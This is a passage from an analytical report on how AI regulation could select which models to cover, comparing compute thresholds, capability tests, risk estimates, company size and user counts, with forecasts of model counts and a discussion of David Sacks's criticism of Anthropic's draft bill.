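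Lowering the threshold further would bring in many university groups, most of them doing medical research. Hooker pointed out that developers can also easily avoid a threshold based on the type of data by keeping the share of biological data low. A regulator could ask about the content of the data, for example whether it includes data on viruses that infect people. The developer knows this before training, but outsiders could hardly check it because they cannot see the data.

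A biological model like this helps an expert more than a novice, because its user needs a laboratory and the skill to turn a sequence into an organism. It has no goals and cannot copy itself to other machines, so the risk it poses is misuse far more than loss of control. This could change if a general-purpose agent operated the model on a novice's behalf. Cohere noted that when one model's output feeds another, counting each model's compute separately may miss the risk of the combination, while adding the totals may exaggerate it.

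No American compute threshold in force is aimed at these models, and the state laws cover only general-purpose ones. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 lists biological weapons among its four main risks, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. For attacks that use smaller models, it relies on its second part, a programme of public defences meant to work "wherever the capability originates".

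### How many models the thresholds will cover

The opposite mistake is to catch models that need no scrutiny, and a fixed threshold makes it more often as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds by 2028. They built the forecast in four steps:

1. They projected the total computation used for AI, with growth of about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold), and the detailed forecast has three times the weight.
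2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. They assumed that each year's largest run would take between 5% and 50% of the training computation, a range based on past years.
4. They divided the computation among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold band of model sizes received about ten times as much computation as the band below it.

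Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
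| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations, up from 24 at the end of 2024, and two above 10^26. At that pace, the number above 10^25 would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast, though the pace is based on only a few months of data.

The totals accelerate because of the fourth step. A band of models ten times as large receives ten times as much computation, so every band contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 if the largest run takes 16% of the year's training computation. As the largest runs grow, more bands lie above a fixed threshold, so each year adds more models than the last. The median total above 10^25 operations rises by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028.

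Only about 15 of the 48 models added in 2028 would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If the danger comes from the most advanced models, the European threshold would cover about two models of little interest for every one worth examining. If it comes from something a model trained with 10^25 operations can already do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, all 48 deserve attention.

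The forecast's medians are probably too low because Epoch AI's database includes only notable models. Kumar and Manning found that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak check because they used data from those years to build it. The number of models subject to legal duties will also differ from the number above the threshold. The EU does not regulate Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, and image generators may not count as general-purpose, but companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

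Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exempt some models from the rules.

### David Sacks and the start-ups

In autumn 2026, the American argument about needless coverage centred on start-ups. On 17 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked Anthropic's draft bill on X. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

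Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's appeal for legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models. He argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

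His description of the threshold is fair. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 operations and only two above 10^27. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $12.5 million at the rental price used earlier, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The point about fixed costs is also sound. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

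The framework in Anthropic (2026) would cover a company only if it trains models above 10^25 operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a $150 million research budget could train a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold, and have no duties under the framework. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's remarks does not mention these conditions.

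Whether the draft bill keeps the size conditions is less certain. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the conditions to the framework and says that the bill's duties fall on "covered developers". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describes the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, which suggests that the conditions survived. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Cimino also concedes that the draft's wording on state laws needs changing to match the framework's intentions, so the translation was not exact throughout.

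If the bill has the framework's conditions, Sacks is wrong about start-ups that fall below both amounts. His claim about what will happen "eventually" is more plausible. The $500 million limit rises with inflation, but AI sales may grow much faster than prices, and training keeps getting cheaper. An established software company could one day exceed both amounts without being near the frontier. Even so, the criteria would be far from covering most of Silicon Valley, and the framework calls for reviewing them at least once a year.

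The size conditions also have the opposite fault. A laboratory with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million could pay for seven runs of 10^26 operations and remain exempt. The amounts are also arbitrary. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gave as examples thresholds of around $100 million in revenue and around $1 billion in research or capital spending. The lower revenue threshold would have covered many more young companies.

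In October 2025, Sacks also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. Exempting small companies fits poorly with that accusation, although a growing rival would face the full cost as soon as it passed $500 million.

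### The California report's four kinds of threshold

Anthropic's proposal already combines two measures, and policymakers have several others to choose from. The study that Governor Newsom requested in the month of his SB 1047 veto, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorts the possible thresholds into four kinds, each with a precedent in another field:

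- **Developer:** the rule depends on a property of the company, such as its number of employees. American firms with at most ten employees do not have to keep certain records of injuries at work.
- **Cost:** the rule depends on what went into the model, such as compute or money. The closest precedent is a clean-air programme that requires permits for plants that can emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
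- **Model:** the rule depends on how the model performs in tests. American law similarly limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, as measured in a laboratory.
- **Impact:** the rule depends on how widely people use the model, in the way that the EU places extra duties on the largest online platforms.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups should look at the size of companies, and one that wants to prevent misuse should look at what models can do. They also ask when the value being tested becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outside verification matters because an earlier AI rule in New York let companies judge for themselves whether it applied to them, which may have left it with little effect.

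### Testing for dangerous abilities

Capability evaluations track danger more closely than compute does. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software measures a skill an attacker would use, and it works equally well on small and large models. Outsiders can also repeat the test, though they need access to the real model, preferably with its safeguards off. Bommasani and colleagues count this repeatability as an advantage over compute, which can be verified only by monitoring the computers a developer uses.

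The main weakness of capability tests is timing, because there is no model to test before training starts. A developer can test partly trained versions during a run, or treat its last model's results as a warning about the next. For example, if a laboratory's current model completed 40% of the steps in a simulated attack on a power grid, a rule could require the laboratory to notify the authorities before training a successor. That would work for gradual progress on a known danger, but not for a sudden jump in capability or for a new company without an earlier model.

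Tests are also easier to manipulate than compute, as Heim and Koessler argued. Bommasani and colleagues add that experts have yet to agree on which evaluations to trust, and suggest that government testing institutes and the companies' own safety frameworks could help build a consensus. In its framework, Anthropic starts with compute and says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall.

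### Estimating the risk directly

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined a more direct approach in a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, which are limits on the risk itself. Under such a threshold, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Estimating that risk means accounting for everything that compute omits, including safeguards, access and the number of users.

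Estimating the risk is the hard part. Suppose the law allows a model to create at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a major attack. An assessor thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone will try, a 1 in 20 chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 50 chance that it then succeeds. The product is 1 in 10,000. If each guess is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,250 or as low as 1 in 80,000. A company that wants to be under the limit can get there by choosing slightly more optimistic guesses, which outsiders can seldom disprove even if they dispute them.

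Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk is harder to evaluate reliably than capability. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to set limits on capabilities, and rely mainly on those limits when making decisions. Risk estimates then help to choose the tests, but the law does not depend on the estimates, which nobody can verify.

### Regulating large developers

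In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching duties to the company instead of the model, which they call entity-based regulation. The duties could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. A company knows its spending before it trains anything, and an auditor can check the accounts. A spending test would also still cover a developer that moves its computation from training to inference, or distils a large model into a small one. Its models may drop below a compute threshold, but its budget stays much the same.

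Regulating the company suits dangers that arise inside a laboratory, such as poor security, agents with too much access and models that help build their successors. These dangers depend on how the company works and may involve many models at once. A rule about the company can cover them all without anyone having to identify which training run created the problem.

Company size is only a rough guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures such as the number of employees. Leading AI developers can have small staffs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built an influential model. A threshold based on headcount would also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Counting research spending instead would avoid part of this problem because it covers only the AI business, but it would still miss a cheap discovery by a small team. Companies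 could also divide the work among partners or move costs to a different heading in their accounts, so the law would need to count affiliates, as California's does for revenue.

### Counting users

The number of users is a good measure of some risks that training compute doesn't capture. A chatbot with 300 million users can spread a medical error further than one with 3,000, regardless of what each cost to train. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has high impact through its reach when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

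Counting users comes too late to guard against catastrophic risk. A model has no outside users while its developer is training it or while only employees use it, and a thief who steals the weights will not be counted. Users of open models are hard to count even after release, because people download and copy the models freely and the developer may not know how many do so. The number of users also does not show whether one of them could do irreparable harm.

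### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Another proposal sets the compute threshold relative to the largest training run to date. In the version Kumar and Manning examine, a regulator would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much computation as that run. Each tenfold band contains about the same number of models, so the regulator's workload stays steady. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with ranges that go as low as 6 and as high as 35. The total does not accelerate as it does above a fixed threshold.

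The regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, so companies must first be required to report the size of their runs. One company's very large run can also exempt its rivals. Suppose the largest run so far used 4 × 10^27 operations, which puts the threshold at 4 × 10^26. If a company then completes a run of 10^29, the threshold rises to 10^28. A rival that next trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations would be exempt, although its model is larger than every other model but one. A legislature could prevent this by setting a fixed maximum for the threshold, but the regulator's workload would then grow.

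Cohere, like Hooker, would instead cover whichever models rank highest on regularly updated benchmarks. It would rank each type of model separately, so a biological model would be compared only with other biological models and could be covered however little compute it used. But regulators could apply this test only to models that already exist.

### Combinations

The table compares the proposals on four questions. There is considerable disagreement about the answers marked "Partly", and several answers could change if testing methods or reporting law changed.

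| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it follow risk? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Partly, from data-centre records | Loosely, and less so with time | Fairly, except near the threshold |
| Compute threshold tied to the largest run | Yes, if the regulator publishes it | Partly, and it requires rivals' totals | Better for new abilities than for old ones | Fairly |
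| Capability evaluations | No, apart from forecasts | Yes, with access to the model | Closely, for dangers that someone tests for | No |
| Company size or research spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Loosely | Fairly, if the law counts affiliates |
| Estimated risk | No | Only the reasoning | Directly, if the estimate is sound | No |
| Number of users | No | Partly, but hardly for open models | Only for harm that grows with use | Fairly |

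No measure does well on all four, which is the main argument for combining measures. The result depends on whether a model must meet every condition or just one. Suppose a compute test selects 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a size test selects 70% and 10%, and the two tests are independent. A law that covers only models selected by both tests would cover 56% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, while a law that covers models selected by either test would cover 94% of dangerous models and 19% of harmless ones.

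The American state laws and Anthropic's framework require both conditions for their main duties, which protects small companies but exempts more of the dangerous models. The EU's approach is broader because the Commission can also designate a model below the EU's threshold, using criteria such as data set size and energy use. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model that meets none of the numerical tests.

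Measures can also be used in sequence, which is closest to what Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use a compute threshold at most as an easy first filter before closer scrutiny. They also want laws to let regulators replace a measure as well as adjust its value. Raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would not help if compute stopped predicting anything useful.

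The draft report drew more than 60 responses. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who commented on the thresholds agreed that they have significant flaws. The legislature followed only part of the report's advice, since SB 53 does not use test results to decide whom the law covers.

### Choosing models before their abilities are known

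Under the existential argument, governments have to identify dangerous training runs before anyone knows what the models will be able to do. Three of the alternative tests don't work that early. There is no trained model to evaluate, risk estimates are guesswork without evaluations, and a user count would be zero.

The remaining measures are a compute threshold, either fixed or tied to the largest run, and the developer's size or spending. All of them track resources, so they work if unprecedented abilities appear first where companies spend the most. They would all miss a small team that reached a dangerous ability with few resources, as might happen with a biological model. Replacing compute with research spending would therefore not address critics' main complaint about compute thresholds.

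Company size and compute suit different rules. For reporting, security and inspection, company size works nearly as well as compute, and it keeps up better with changes in training methods. It is of little use for a cap, because a limit on a company's budget does not determine how powerful any one model may become. With a compute cap, the developer can stop a particular training run when it reaches a set amount of compute. A limit on capabilities could also stop a run if examiners tested the model at intervals, but only for abilities they had thought to look for. People who fear an unknown ability, and want to forbid the training that might produce it, have no better measure than compute.
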